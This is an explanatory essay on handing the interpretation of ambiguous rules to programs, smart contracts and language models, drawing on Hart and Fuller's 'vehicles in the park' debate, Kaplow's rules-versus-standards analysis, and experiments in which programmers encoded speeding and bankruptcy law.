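# Delegating the Interpretation of Ambiguous Rules to Automated Systems: The Risks of Code as Law

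## What does it mean to let a machine interpret a rule?

Laws, contracts, school policies and prize criteria are written in general words, which do not always settle what should happen in a particular case. Traditionally a judge, an official, an arbitrator or the parties themselves decided such cases, but organisations now hand part of the work to computers. The US tax authority offers a program that answers questions about deductions, traders lock money in programs that pay it out automatically, and employers, school districts and some judges ask language models, which are AI systems trained on text, what words mean. "Code as law" is the claim that what a program permits or prevents settles what people may do. Some people mean it as a description of how computers already govern conduct, while others mean it as a principle that everyone ought to respect.

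The stock example of an unclear rule is a ban on vehicles in a public park. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) observed that the ban plainly covers a car, and asked about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Nothing about a toy car settles whether it is a "vehicle", so "someone must take the responsibility" of deciding. Lon Fuller, in a reply recounted in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), denied that the words alone could settle any case. When a machine applies the ban, somebody has still decided what counts as a vehicle or allowed that decision to happen. It is usually a different person, acting at a different time, and visitors to the park may be unable to see the decision or reverse it.

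### Ambiguity, vagueness and incompleteness

A word is ambiguous when it has two or more separate meanings, and vague when it has one meaning with unclear borders. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives "harmful" as an example of an ambiguous word, since the harm could be physical, emotional or reputational, and "tall" as an example of a vague one, since no particular height makes a person tall. "Vehicle" in the park rule is mostly vague, because people know roughly what it means but may not be sure whether it includes a skateboard.

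The best-known ambiguity in contract law comes from *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an English case heard in the Court of Exchequer in 1864. Raffles had agreed to sell 125 bales of cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay", but two ships named Peerless sailed from Bombay, one in October and the other in December. Raffles offered cotton from the December ship, and the buyers refused it because they had meant the October one. Raffles's counsel argued that any ship of that name would do, and that the clause only ended the contract if the ship sank. Pollock, one of the judges, compared the contract to buying wine from a named estate in France or Spain when two estates share the name. When the buyers' counsel replied that the two sides had never agreed on the same thing, the judges stopped him and found for the buyers without giving reasons.

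Retellings of the case often supply reasons for the court's decision. Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, a newsletter article on AI and the drafting of rules, says the court held that the phrase was latently ambiguous, but in the report of the case the expression "latent ambiguity" comes from counsel. The court also ruled on the written pleadings, before any jury had heard what either side meant.

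Suppose a program had held the buyers' money, with an instruction to pay when the cotton arrived on a ship named Peerless. It would have paid Raffles, following the reading his counsel argued for and the judges rejected, even though no one had chosen that reading over the alternative. The program could have withheld payment only if its author had already thought of the second ship.

A rule is incomplete when its author did not provide for a case. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classroom policy, "students cannot use AI for their homework", and a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course. The policy clearly does not prohibit this, but it does not address it either, so a careful reader may hesitate to call it permitted.

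The same paper quantifies such ambiguity by measuring how far readers disagree. Each reader answers whether the policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it. A reader who answers "permits" and "does not prohibit" scores 1, the opposite answers score 0, and a "no" to both questions scores one half. If m is the average score across readers, the ambiguity of the policy in that case is 4m(1 − m). The result is 0 when all readers agree on a definite answer and 1 when they split evenly. If every reader answers "no" to both questions about the student and her quiz, m is one half and the result is again 1, even though the readers agree perfectly. The measure therefore gives the same score to a gap in a policy as to an even split over its wording.

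### A programmer fixes the meaning in advance

Suppose the park replaces its warden with an automatic gate. A programmer now has to encode the ban (turn it into instructions a computer can execute), and so needs a test for what counts as a "vehicle". Hart described a judge who creates such a test by taking three features of an ordinary car (it normally travels on land, it can carry a person, it can propel itself) and treating them as the definition in every case. This test would allow bicycles and aeroplanes but ban an electric toy car, a motorised wheelchair, and an ambulance on its way to a collapsed jogger.

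Here the programmer decides how to interpret the rule, perhaps months before the wheelchair arrives, and may not notice making a choice. People with access to the program can find that choice in it, but the visitor sees only a closed gate. In principle, the park can easily reverse the decision by rewriting the test or posting an attendant with a key, but this depends on the park having kept someone who will listen to the complaint.

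Real systems of this kind sometimes leave the user to interpret the ambiguous word. The US Internal Revenue Service's Interactive Tax Assistant asks taxpayers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". Drawing on a study by Blank and Osofsky, Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the questions force unusual facts into prepared templates. A taxpayer may rely on the tool's answer and learn only later that courts disagree.

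### A smart contract executes the meaning without appeal

A blockchain is a record of transactions shared by many computers, whose owners need not know or trust one another. The computers each keep a copy and add new entries in batches called blocks. No single owner can rewrite the record, because each block contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it. Changing an old entry would invalidate every later fingerprint, and the other computers would reject the altered copy.

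A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them when certain conditions are met. Nick Szabo, who was using the term by 1996, gave the example of a vending machine, which releases a drink when a coin goes in, so neither buyer nor seller has to trust the other. A smart contract is not necessarily a legal contract. Its author normally cannot change it once it is on the blockchain, unless the program includes a way to do so.

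Such a program has access only to data on the blockchain. It has no direct access to what happens at a park gate or who won an election. An oracle supplies a fact or judgement from outside, and it can be a sensor, a company that publishes data, or a group of people who vote. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, uses an oracle named UMA to handle disputes over outcomes.

In the park, each visitor might lock a deposit in a smart contract that pays the park if an oracle reports a vehicle. If the program contains the three-feature test and the oracle reports only the features, the programmer has decided what counts as a vehicle, as with the gate. If the program just refers to "a vehicle", whoever runs the oracle decides. Unlike the gate's program, a program on a public blockchain can be inspected by anyone, though few visitors could read it.

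This arrangement differs most from the gate in how its results can be undone. The wheelchair user's deposit moves as soon as the report comes in, and a park manager who thinks the outcome absurd cannot cancel the transfer, only send the money back afterwards. Any other reversal requires either an override that the program's author wrote into it or an agreement among the people who run the network to change the record. The people who run Ethereum, the most popular blockchain for smart contracts, agreed to such a change in 2016, after an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO.

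### A language model reads the words afresh

The park could instead give its warden a language model. The warden describes each arrival and asks whether the rule applies. No one has to define "vehicle" beforehand, and the model can take the purpose of the ban into account and exempt the ambulance. Hassan and De Filippi (2018) saw this advantage in machine learning generally, because its rules adapt and so recover some of the flexibility of legal language. They also warned that such systems had shown bias against minorities.

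Here it is harder to say who made the interpretive choice. The answer about the skateboard depends on the text the model learned from, the developer's later training, the wording of the warden's question, and partly chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams asked a version of ChatGPT whether "vehicle" includes a bus, a bicycle, a skateboard and other objects. They ran each prompt 100 times because they considered the spread of replies better evidence than a single "best" answer, but a warden at a gate will ask only once. They then compared the replies with a survey of more than 2,800 people.

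The choice of model also affects how a rule is interpreted. Dong and colleagues cite an experiment in which different executors of the same "constitution", a list of written principles meant to govern AI systems, agreed only 73% of the time. Whoever selects the model and phrases the question therefore has some of the power to interpret the rule, and may regard both choices as technical details.

A single answer is easy to overturn if someone knows there is a reason to. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", and it ran its catalogue through ChatGPT instead of reviewing each book by hand. The Bible, an example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, is a borderline case under such a law, and a bare "yes" or "no" hides that. Putting a book back on the shelf takes a minute, but a librarian with a list of verdicts can't tell which ones were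 close. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede, courts and agencies also settle on one meaning where several are defensible, but they usually identify who decided, give reasons, and allow appeals.

### How a description became a principle

The slogan "code is law" goes back to Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor who argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software and hardware regulate conduct much as law does. For example, he wrote in an April 1999 column, *The Code Is the Law*, that "no one seemed to notice" when Netscape added cookies to its browser in 1995 and made it easier to track people on the web, whereas the first attempt by Congress to regulate indecency online caused uproar.

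Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, considered a website that admits only adults. Its designers could accept a certificate that proves only the visitor's age, or demand one that also reveals name, address and occupation. Users of the second design lose privacy without any change in the law. Lessig concluded that some regulation is unavoidable because people write the code, and that the open question is whether the public has a part in their choices. He warned against leaving the power of code to programmers and companies, and he wanted citizens to examine software as critically as they examine legislation.

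Some blockchain advocates adopted the phrase "code is law" but changed its meaning. When Ethereum altered its record in 2016, a minority rejected the change and continued the original version as Ethereum Classic. Its founding declaration, published that August, described the blockchain as "absolute truth" and supported its immutability, meaning that nobody may rewrite it (Ethereum Classic, 2016). The project's technical reference, *Code Is Law Principle*, defines the principle as the claim that no one has the right to censor the execution of code on that blockchain, which was not part of Lessig's thesis.

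Myers explains in *“Code Is Law” Shall Be The Whole Of The Law* that if "code is law" is a norm, the effects of an attack must stand, even if the program did something its developers never intended. The only remedy is to write better code next time. Many people in the same field reject this view. McIntyre (2024), in *ETC Proof of Work Course*, contrasts Ethereum Classic's philosophy with Ethereum's "social consensus", which he blames for weakening Ethereum's security.

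Lessig's description cannot justify the norm. The fact that a program will transfer the money does not settle who is entitled to keep it. Ethereum Classic defends the norm as protection against censorship and outside interference, because people who can reverse a theft can also reverse a payment they dislike. This is a serious reason to limit powers of reversal, but it does not show that the code's result in the wheelchair case was right. Zou, in *Code: And Other Laws of Blockchain*, also argues that blockchains do not stand outside the legal system.

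### The case for delegation

Letting machines interpret rules has benefits. Free Systems describes human judgement as "scarce, expensive, fallible" and argues that its scarcity has limited the kinds of institutions people could build. An automatic gate works at three in the morning, and the Iowa district did not have to go through every book itself. Machines can also decide small claims that would otherwise often get no decision. A smart contract, for example, can pay a stranger in another country who could never afford to sue for the money.

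A second argument for encoding the rule is fairness. Dong and colleagues note that vague rules give officials more room to enforce them selectively. American courts can strike down criminal statutes for being too vague. A warden with discretion over "vehicle" can fine a teenager on a skateboard and let a friend on a moped through. The encoded test applies the same criteria to both, and if the park publishes it, visitors know what is allowed before they leave home.

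These advantages are greatest where the rule leaves little open to interpretation. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on the formalisation of law, lists deadline calculations, tax computations and eligibility rules as candidates, and contrasts them with standards of reasonableness. When a rule leaves more open, the same qualities become less attractive. A program with a bad definition turns away every wheelchair, whereas different wardens would have turned away only some. Because language models are cheap and always available, a questionable reading can spread across thousands of decisions. Consistency would be the main reason to accept that risk, but judging by the 73% figure, the models do not reliably deliver it. Favouritism also remains possible, since someone who wants mopeds in the park now has reason to befriend the person who writes the definition instead of the warden.

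## Why can rules not be written so that they need no interpretation?

Park managers who trust neither their wardens nor their programmers to interpret a rule might try to define "vehicle" so completely that nobody has anything left to decide. They could add clauses on wheelchairs, prams, ambulances and battery-powered toys, and another clause whenever something new appeared. Several philosophers argued in the middle of the twentieth century that nobody could ever finish such a list. Their arguments differ, and each proves less than people sometimes claim.

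### Open texture

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. He asked what we should say about the cat next door if it grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after it died. We might call it an extraordinary cat or a new species, and past use of the word "cat" doesn't determine which. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as open-textured if there could be an object for which neither past usage nor the facts settle whether the word applies.

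Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which people can remove with a sharper definition, for instance by agreeing to call a man "tall" if his height is at least 1.835 metres. His example of open texture, which a sharper definition does not remove, was "gold". Chemists could identify gold precisely by its spectrum, but a substance might one day pass every chemical test for gold and also emit a new sort of radiation. Until that happens, nobody knows which part of the definition needs more work. A less exotic example, which Shapiro and Roberts take from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, is "mother". The word caused little trouble until one woman could supply the egg, another carry the foetus and a third raise the child.

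This argument proves that no definition excludes every possible doubt, but not that doubts are common. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, calls Waismann's examples extravagant, and a tax form that has worked for forty years still works even if someone can imagine radioactive gold. Many philosophers also hold that "gold" refers to whatever has the right underlying structure, so science will eventually settle the strange cases. This does not apply to "vehicle", which has no underlying structure for scientists to discover. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* also objects that Waismann did not properly separate cases where a word has no correct application from cases where we cannot know it. That distinction matters in philosophy but not much to a warden, who has to decide either way.

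Hart brought the term into legal theory. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he also argued that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not fully decided what they want. A council that bans cars from a park has chosen quiet over the convenience of drivers, but it never considered whether quiet matters more than the pleasure of children in electric toy cars. Research into the council's intentions will not settle the question, because the council had no intention on this point. Somebody has to decide when a child arrives in a toy car. A strict definition written beforehand would also decide the case, but, as Hart put it, "in the dark".

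Adding instructions on how to interpret a rule can reduce uncertainty about its meaning but not remove it. Lawyers have many such instructions, known as canons of interpretation, and Hart argued that they leave some uncertainty because they also consist of general words. The same is true of canons given to a language model in a prompt.

Hart thought that general words have a "core" of settled cases, such as the car, and a "penumbra" of debatable ones around it. He also explained why some rules need little interpretation. Almost nothing outweighs the importance of not killing people, so lawmakers can forbid killing and list a few exceptions, such as self-defence, without prejudging much. A rule about which side of the road to drive on also needs little interpretation, because either side will do if everyone knows which one it is. A requirement to take "reasonable care" needs more, because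 the precautions worth taking depend on how burdensome they would be in each situation. A programmer would do better to encode rules like the first two.

Hart also rejected the common complaint that rigid judges use too much logic. Logic determines what follows from a definition of "vehicle" but not which definition to choose, so a gate that turns away a wheelchair is no more logical than one that lets it in.

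### The truck on the pedestal

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, attacked Hart's view that language alone fixes a rule's core. He imagined that some residents want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, while others consider it an eyesore and invoke the ban on vehicles. The truck is as clearly a vehicle as any car, but it is far from clear that the ban applies to it. As Schauer points out, Fuller would presumably have had little objection to the idea of a penumbra.

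Fuller explained the easy cases differently, arguing that they too depend on the rule's purpose. We readily exclude a noisy car because we can see that it defeats the ban whether the council wanted to protect quiet or pedestrians. We do not notice that we are considering purpose because every plausible purpose gives the same result.

His other example is a law that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. Police bring two men before a judge. One is a passenger who dozed off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. The other had brought a blanket and a pillow and settled down for the night, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. On the wording alone, the judge should fine the passenger and release the other man. Fuller asked whether a judge who instead fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would be unfaithful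 to the law, and he plainly expected the answer "no". An automated system that issued a fine whenever a camera detected closed eyes would always fine the passenger.

Fuller's examples show that a case can fall within the words of a rule and still leave a real question about what the rule requires. The wording still matters, though. The truck is a puzzle only because it is obviously a vehicle, and if "vehicle" had no meaning apart from the purpose of the ban, the residents who dislike the memorial could not cite the ban against it. A rule's purpose can also be as uncertain as its wording. A silent electric car disturbs nobody's peace but could still run over a child. Anyone who interprets the ban by its purpose has to decide which of its purposes counts, and the council may never have ranked them.

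### No rule contains the rules for its own application

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the more general problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that any explanation of how to follow a rule can itself be misread. A walker could take a signpost to mean the opposite of the direction it points in, and could also misread a second sign put up to explain the first. Similarly, someone using a table that matches words to pictures could read straight across each row or follow some other pattern, and could misread arrows added to show the right one. At some point a person has to apply the instructions without further instructions.

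The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle about arithmetic in 1982. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents it, you have never dealt with numbers larger than 57, and you work out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic tells you that by "plus" you always meant "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when the numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so your answer should have been 5. Every sum you have done fits both meanings. If you appeal to the general rule you learned at school, the sceptic reinterprets that rule as well.

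Kripke argued that a machine built to add would not settle what the rule for addition requires. A real machine can jam or run out of memory, and we call that a malfunction only because we already have an idea of what its designer meant it to do. Wittgenstein had noticed that people speak of a machine as if its future movements were already inside it, and forget that the parts could bend or melt.

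When a rule is written as code, the program produces an output without anyone interpreting the rule at that moment, so in one sense it ends the regress of signs explaining signs. But nobody can tell from the program alone whether that output is what the rule required. Identifying a bug means comparing what the program does with what someone intended. People who hold that the result of the code must always stand have given up that comparison, at least when deciding who keeps the money.

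Wittgenstein's argument shows that the author of a rule relies on customs that the rule does not record. Readers sometimes conclude from it that rules mean whatever anyone likes, which he called a misunderstanding. Most people follow most signposts correctly without interpreting them, because they have learned a shared custom, and an inexact instruction such as "Stand roughly here" usually works well. A programmer has to replace some of these customs with explicit instructions. A language model may have absorbed many of them from its training text, but only experiments can show how many.

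### The price of precision

Even where lawyers could write a more precise rule, it may not be worth the expense. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 90 km/h. A court gives a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", its content afterwards, when it decides whether a particular driver complied. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate matter, since a rule can be one line long or fill a volume. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right content in advance. Standards usually cost more to apply, and private people bear part of that cost when they need to find out what they may do.

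Rules are therefore cheaper than standards when the same kind of case comes up often. Suppose a rule costs 100,000 to draft and 10 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 10,000 to draft and 100 to apply. The rule costs 90,000 more to draft but saves 90 per case, so it is cheaper only after 1,000 cases, when each has cost 110,000.

If a machine can apply the standard for 11 per case, the rule saves only 1 per case, and the break-even point moves to 90,000 cases.

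| Number of cases | Rule | Standard applied by people | Standard applied by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101,000 | 20,000 | 11,100 |
| 1,000 | 110,000 | 110,000 | 21,000 |
| 5,000 | 150,000 | 510,000 | 65,000 |
| 90,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,010,000 | 1,000,000 |

An agency with 5,000 cases a year now has a reason not to write a rule, although it used to have a strong reason to write one. If the machine's cost fell to 10 per case, the rule would never become cheaper than the machine, however many cases the agency had.

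In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that lawmakers would state a general goal and machines would translate it into a "micro-directive", a specific command for each person in each situation. A car, for example, would display the lawful speed for that road, in that weather, at that moment, so the driver would not have to follow a fixed limit or guess what a court would consider reasonable. The command would be as clear as a rule and as sensitive to circumstances as a standard. Casey and Niblett promised "all of the benefits of both rules and standards without the costs of either" (quoted in Pasquale, *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, 2019).

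The arithmetic supports part of this prediction. When applying a standard costs almost nothing, someone can apply it before the driver acts, and the difference in timing on which Kaplow based his distinction mostly disappears. But the result depends heavily on cheap decisions also being good ones. If the machine makes a mistake in one case out of 100, and each mistake costs 200 to correct, the errors add 2 to the average cost of a case. The break-even point then falls from 90,000 cases to 30,000, assuming that officials who apply the rule make no such mistakes. With one mistake in ten cases, it falls to about 4,300.

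Cost per case leaves out a further difficulty. The model is based on the assumption that the content of the law is information, which somebody can gather sooner or later at a price. On Hart's account, part of that content does not exist until somebody chooses between competing interests. A machine that tells a child whether her toy car may enter has made that choice, however little it cost. Pasquale objects that such automation only moves responsibility from judges and regulators to the people who write the software. He also expects most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code to fail, as attempts to replace every standard with a rule have failed. His objection is stronger against fixed code than against a system that interprets the standard afresh each time, although someone still has to answer for the interpretation.

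Private agreements have gaps for similar reasons. Suppose a bakery and a flour mill would have to spend 2,000 to negotiate what happens if a flood closes the only bridge between them. If the chance of such a flood is one in 1,000 and a dispute over it would cost 500,000, the clause is worth 500 to them, so they sensibly leave it out. Economists call such contracts incomplete. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (a different Hart) argued in 1986 that when a contract does not cover a situation, the owner of the asset decides what happens to it, and that ownership matters largely for this reason. If the asset is in a smart contract, there may be no owner in a position to decide, and the program will follow its instructions even in a situation that the people who wrote it had good reason not to consider.

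### The case for following the letter

Literal reading can still be reasonable, and Schauer defended it in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). To have a rule, he argued, is to follow a generalisation even in some cases where it does not serve its purpose. If a warden may ignore the ban on vehicles whenever he thinks that applying it would not serve its purpose, the ban has no force of its own, and the council might as well have told him to do what is best for the park. Having rules therefore means accepting some bad results. This can be worthwhile when the people who apply the rules are rushed, biased or badly informed, because their exceptions may do more harm than the bad results of following the rule.

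Textualists, who hold that judges should apply what the words of a statute meant to ordinary readers when it was passed, have a related worry about the power of judges. Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court until 2016, was the best-known textualist. Hundreds of legislators vote for a statute, often for different reasons, and many statutes are compromises deliberately written to advance a goal only so far. A judge who looks for "the purpose" behind such a text can easily read his own purpose into it.

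Prosecutors charged William McBoyle under a federal law against transporting stolen motor vehicles after he moved a stolen aeroplane between states. The purpose of that law surely extended to aircraft, but in 1931 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because people should be able to tell from ordinary language what will send them to prison. Hart, who used the case as an illustration, accepted that preferring the obvious meaning of criminal statutes can be a deliberate social policy, though possibly a bad one. He also observed that attending to a law's purpose does not guarantee justice, since judges in Nazi Germany who chose sentences to terrorise the public were also deciding intelligently and with a purpose.

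### How a literal judge differs from a program

A program differs from even a strict literalist judge, who has ways to avoid an outrageous result. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), a sheriff had arrested a mail carrier who was wanted for murder, and prosecutors then charged the sheriff with obstructing the mail. Although he had obstructed it, the Supreme Court held that the statute did not apply to him, since courts should presume that a legislature did not intend an absurd consequence. The Court cited an old law of Bologna against drawing blood in the streets, which did not extend to a surgeon who treated a man who had collapsed there. Textualists dispute how far this doctrine should reach, but most accept some version of it.

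Other remedies change a rule's effect without reinterpreting it. Aristotle described equity as a correction of law where its generality makes it go wrong, and for centuries England had a separate court, the Chancery, that could relieve people of harsh results under the ordinary law. People can also decline to enforce a rule. The officer in Fuller's station could have woken the passenger and walked on, prosecutors drop cases, and juries acquit people who are technically guilty. Traffic police usually tolerate driving slightly over the speed limit, whereas programmers asked to encode a limit have to decide whether to include any tolerance.

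A programmer can write exceptions too, but has to list them. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* attributes to Hart the claim that nobody can list all the exceptions to a legal rule. If Hart was right, people who apply legal rules always work with some unwritten exceptions, and a program contains only the written ones. Schauer defended rules, but he thought that officials should normally follow a rule and could depart from it when the reasons were strong enough. A program with no provision for human intervention cannot do that. Pasquale gives the example of a red-light camera that takes a fine directly from the driver's bank account, with no appeal. Such a camera rules out favouritism, but it would also fine a driver who crossed the line to let an ambulance pass.

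### Vagueness on purpose

People who write rules also often want them to be vague. Hart noted that a legislature may require an industry to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work, and leave an agency that knows the industry to fill in the details. Diplomats and business partners use vague or ambiguous words because they can agree on them when they cannot agree on anything more exact.

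In November 1967, after the Six-Day War, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which called for the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has neither "the" nor "all" before "territories". Israel read it as allowing Israel to keep some of the land, while Arab governments read it as requiring withdrawal from all of the land and could cite the French version in support. A draft that settled the question would probably have lost votes from one side or the other. But the ambiguity also allowed the disagreement to continue, and the delay benefited whoever held the land.

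To encode such an agreement, the parties would have to settle what they left open. Suppose two partners agree that one will pay the other a bonus for "satisfactory" work. If they then put the money in a smart contract, they have to specify what counts as satisfactory, perhaps delivery within 30 days and fewer than five defects. They may quarrel over these numbers and abandon a deal that would have gone well, since the work is usually fine and the question never arises. Or they may leave the numbers to the programmer, whose choice will favor one of them without either realizing it.

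## What happens to a rule when programmers turn it into code?

Programmers can turn the same rule into programs that enforce it differently, even when the rule is a speed limit, which ought to be one of the easiest to encode. The limit is a number, sensors can measure a car's speed, and a speeding driver is usually liable whatever she intended. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper presented at Stanford in April 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to write software that issued speeding tickets for the same recorded drive, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The programs issued different numbers of tickets, even though all the programmers had exact figures for the car's speed and the limits.

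### One drive, 52 programs

The researchers took the speeds from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and compiled the speed limits by hand. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks to write the code. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". They gave another group a written specification as well, which a lawyer and a computer scientist had reviewed. They also explained that specification aloud to the remaining group.

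Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that, over a commute of about an hour, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Some students, especially those told to follow the letter of the law, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would have. The groups had different instructions, so this range overstates how much people disagree when they read the same text. The programmers also had no legal training.

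Much of the difficulty lay in deciding what counts as one offence. An officer with a speed gun measures a passing car and writes one ticket, so traffic law had little need to define where one act of speeding ends and the next begins. A sensor that measures the car continuously makes the question unavoidable. Suppose the limit is 45 mph and the sensor records these speeds, one per second:

44, 46, 47, 45, 46, 52, 53, 51, 44, 46

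Seven of the ten readings are above 45. They form three unbroken runs because the car twice drops back to the limit or below it.

| What the programmer treats as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 7 |
| Each unbroken run above the limit | 3 |
| Each unbroken run more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| Each unbroken run more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

The sensor also affects the number of tickets. If it took a reading only every two seconds, starting with the first reading, it would record 44, 47, 46, 53 and 44. The program that counts readings would issue three tickets instead of seven. The program that counts runs would issue one instead of three, because the sensor missed the moment when the car slowed to 45 and the last reading of 46. An engineer who chose a cheaper, slower sensor would change the penalty without changing the program or the law.

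All four programs have the speed limit right, but they differ on a question the legislature probably never considered, much as Hart's council never considered toy cars. A judge facing the question for the first time would explain her answer in a particular case, and a higher court could correct it. The students answered it for every driver at once, and a motorist who received seven tickets in the post would have no obvious way to find out why.

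### The tolerance that nobody wrote down

Police officers usually let drivers exceed the speed limit by about 5 to 10 mph. This is partly leniency, but the experiment also showed a practical reason for it. The driver had set the cruise control to the speed limit, and the car still exceeded it on hilly ground. A program with no tolerance would have fined someone who was doing everything reasonable to comply.

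*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), by the researchers from the speeding experiment, argues that legislatures write many laws on the unstated assumption that officials will be lenient. If drivers and police have long treated a 45 mph limit as if it were 50, a program that enforces the limit literally in effect lowers it by 5 mph, although no legislature voted for that. The paper proposes that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human judgement, and even some inefficiency, at another. For instance, if cameras detect the offences, people should decide which ones to punish.

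Programmers can write a tolerance into the code. Red-light cameras, for example, often have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Supporters of automation could argue that a published tolerance is fairer than one that depends on an officer's mood. A tolerance works well for hills and inaccurate speedometers. It works less well for a driver taking an injured child to hospital, because she may be 20 mph over the limit and no general tolerance can be that generous. Hartzog told Ars Technica that automated enforcement requires people to predict the different circumstances before the law takes effect.

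The students apparently saw the problem. When the researchers asked whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and the other said she would if she could secretly exempt herself in the code. Shay and her colleagues recommended that an organisation set standards for automated enforcement and that the code be open to inspection. They also warned against leaving the encoding to contractors, because seemingly minor details may need a decision from someone with the authority to make rules.

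Sometimes the people in charge depart from the written rule on purpose. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a paper on the automated system that calls balls and strikes, identifies a deliberate gap between a clear rule and the version the technology enforces. Such a gap is easier to defend than the students' choices if the organisation that owns the rule chose the gap and announced it. Even so, anyone who wants to know the rule in force can no longer rely on the rulebook.

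### Who supplies the missing numbers?

Other traffic rules have no number in them, so the programmer has to provide one. *LawBreaker* (2022) describes a system that tests self-driving cars against China's traffic laws in a simulator. For one law that the researchers considered vague, part of their translation requires the car to slow to below 0.5 within two units of time and stay below that speed until no vehicle with priority is ahead. A program that checks for violations needs a threshold like this, though a person can apply a duty to give way without one.

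An arbitrary threshold does little harm in a simulator test, but more is at stake when software checks whether lorry and bus drivers in the European Union have taken the rest periods required by law. A device called a tachograph records when the vehicle is moving and when it is standing still. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examined the regulation and found it often unclear. It concluded that programmers rather than legislators were deciding what was lawful, and argued that laws meant for computers need to be much more precise.

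Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, use "computational law" for any law that its makers intend software to enforce. They too warn that ordinary language leaves such laws underspecified and open to several interpretations. More precise language does not prevent every fault, though. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) collects mathematical faults in European traffic regulations and observes that some could have gone unnoticed even if the legislature had written the law in something close to code.

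Suppose a regulation counts every clock minute in which a lorry moves as a full minute of driving. A driver who edges forward in a queue for the last five seconds of one minute and the first five seconds of the next has driven for ten seconds, but the record shows two minutes. If he had started five seconds later, it would show one. The rule is unambiguous, and any programmer would encode it the same way, but its results are silly. People discover this only by trying cases or working out the mathematics.

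### Fifteen translations of a bankruptcy law

The programmers in the speeding experiment worked without lawyers, on a rule with little legal content. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested two popular recommendations for doing better: encoding only laws with a settled meaning and putting a legal expert on the team. They recruited 19 computer scientists and six law students and formed 15 teams. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a web tool that asked users questions and predicted whether an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code applied to them.

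Bankruptcy allows people to escape many of their debts, but the excerpt lists some that they still have to pay. These include debts for certain kinds of fraud, child support and alimony, and money owed for education, unless repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Escher and colleagues chose this text because only part of it is settled. Courts all agree that a judge must consider each debt separately, but they disagree about what "undue hardship" means.

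A tool can mislead people even about the settled part of a rule. For example, a woman might owe $9,000 in medical bills, $4,000 in child support and $20,000 in student loans. Bankruptcy can cancel the medical bills but not the child support, and whether it can cancel the student loans depends on hardship. A tool that asks whether she owes child support and then gives one answer for all her debts might persuade her that bankruptcy is useless, although it would relieve her of $9,000.

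The researchers tested the finished tools on invented debtors with several kinds of debt, and most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice. Several teams had concluded that people who commit fraud could escape their debts by taking out a student loan. One programmer said this "doesn't seem right" but thought it was what the text meant. A judge would probably have treated such an absurd result as a reason to reread the text, as the Supreme Court did when it refused to punish the sheriff who had arrested a mail carrier.

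The unsettled part of the law caused a different problem, because courts apply different tests. Most federal appeals courts use the Brunner test, which requires the debtor to prove that she could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that she has tried in good faith to repay. Courts in the First and Eighth Circuits use a more lenient test, under which they consider her resources, her necessary expenses, and "any other relevant facts and circumstances". A faithful tool would therefore have to account for where she lives, and under the lenient test no fixed list of questions could cover everything a judge may consider. The teams' tools typically made the law appear stricter than it is.

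This error is especially harmful in a tool that gives advice. A court will probably correct a debtor who wrongly believes she qualifies, but a debtor who wrongly believes she doesn't may never apply, and then no judge or lawyer will see the tool's mistake.

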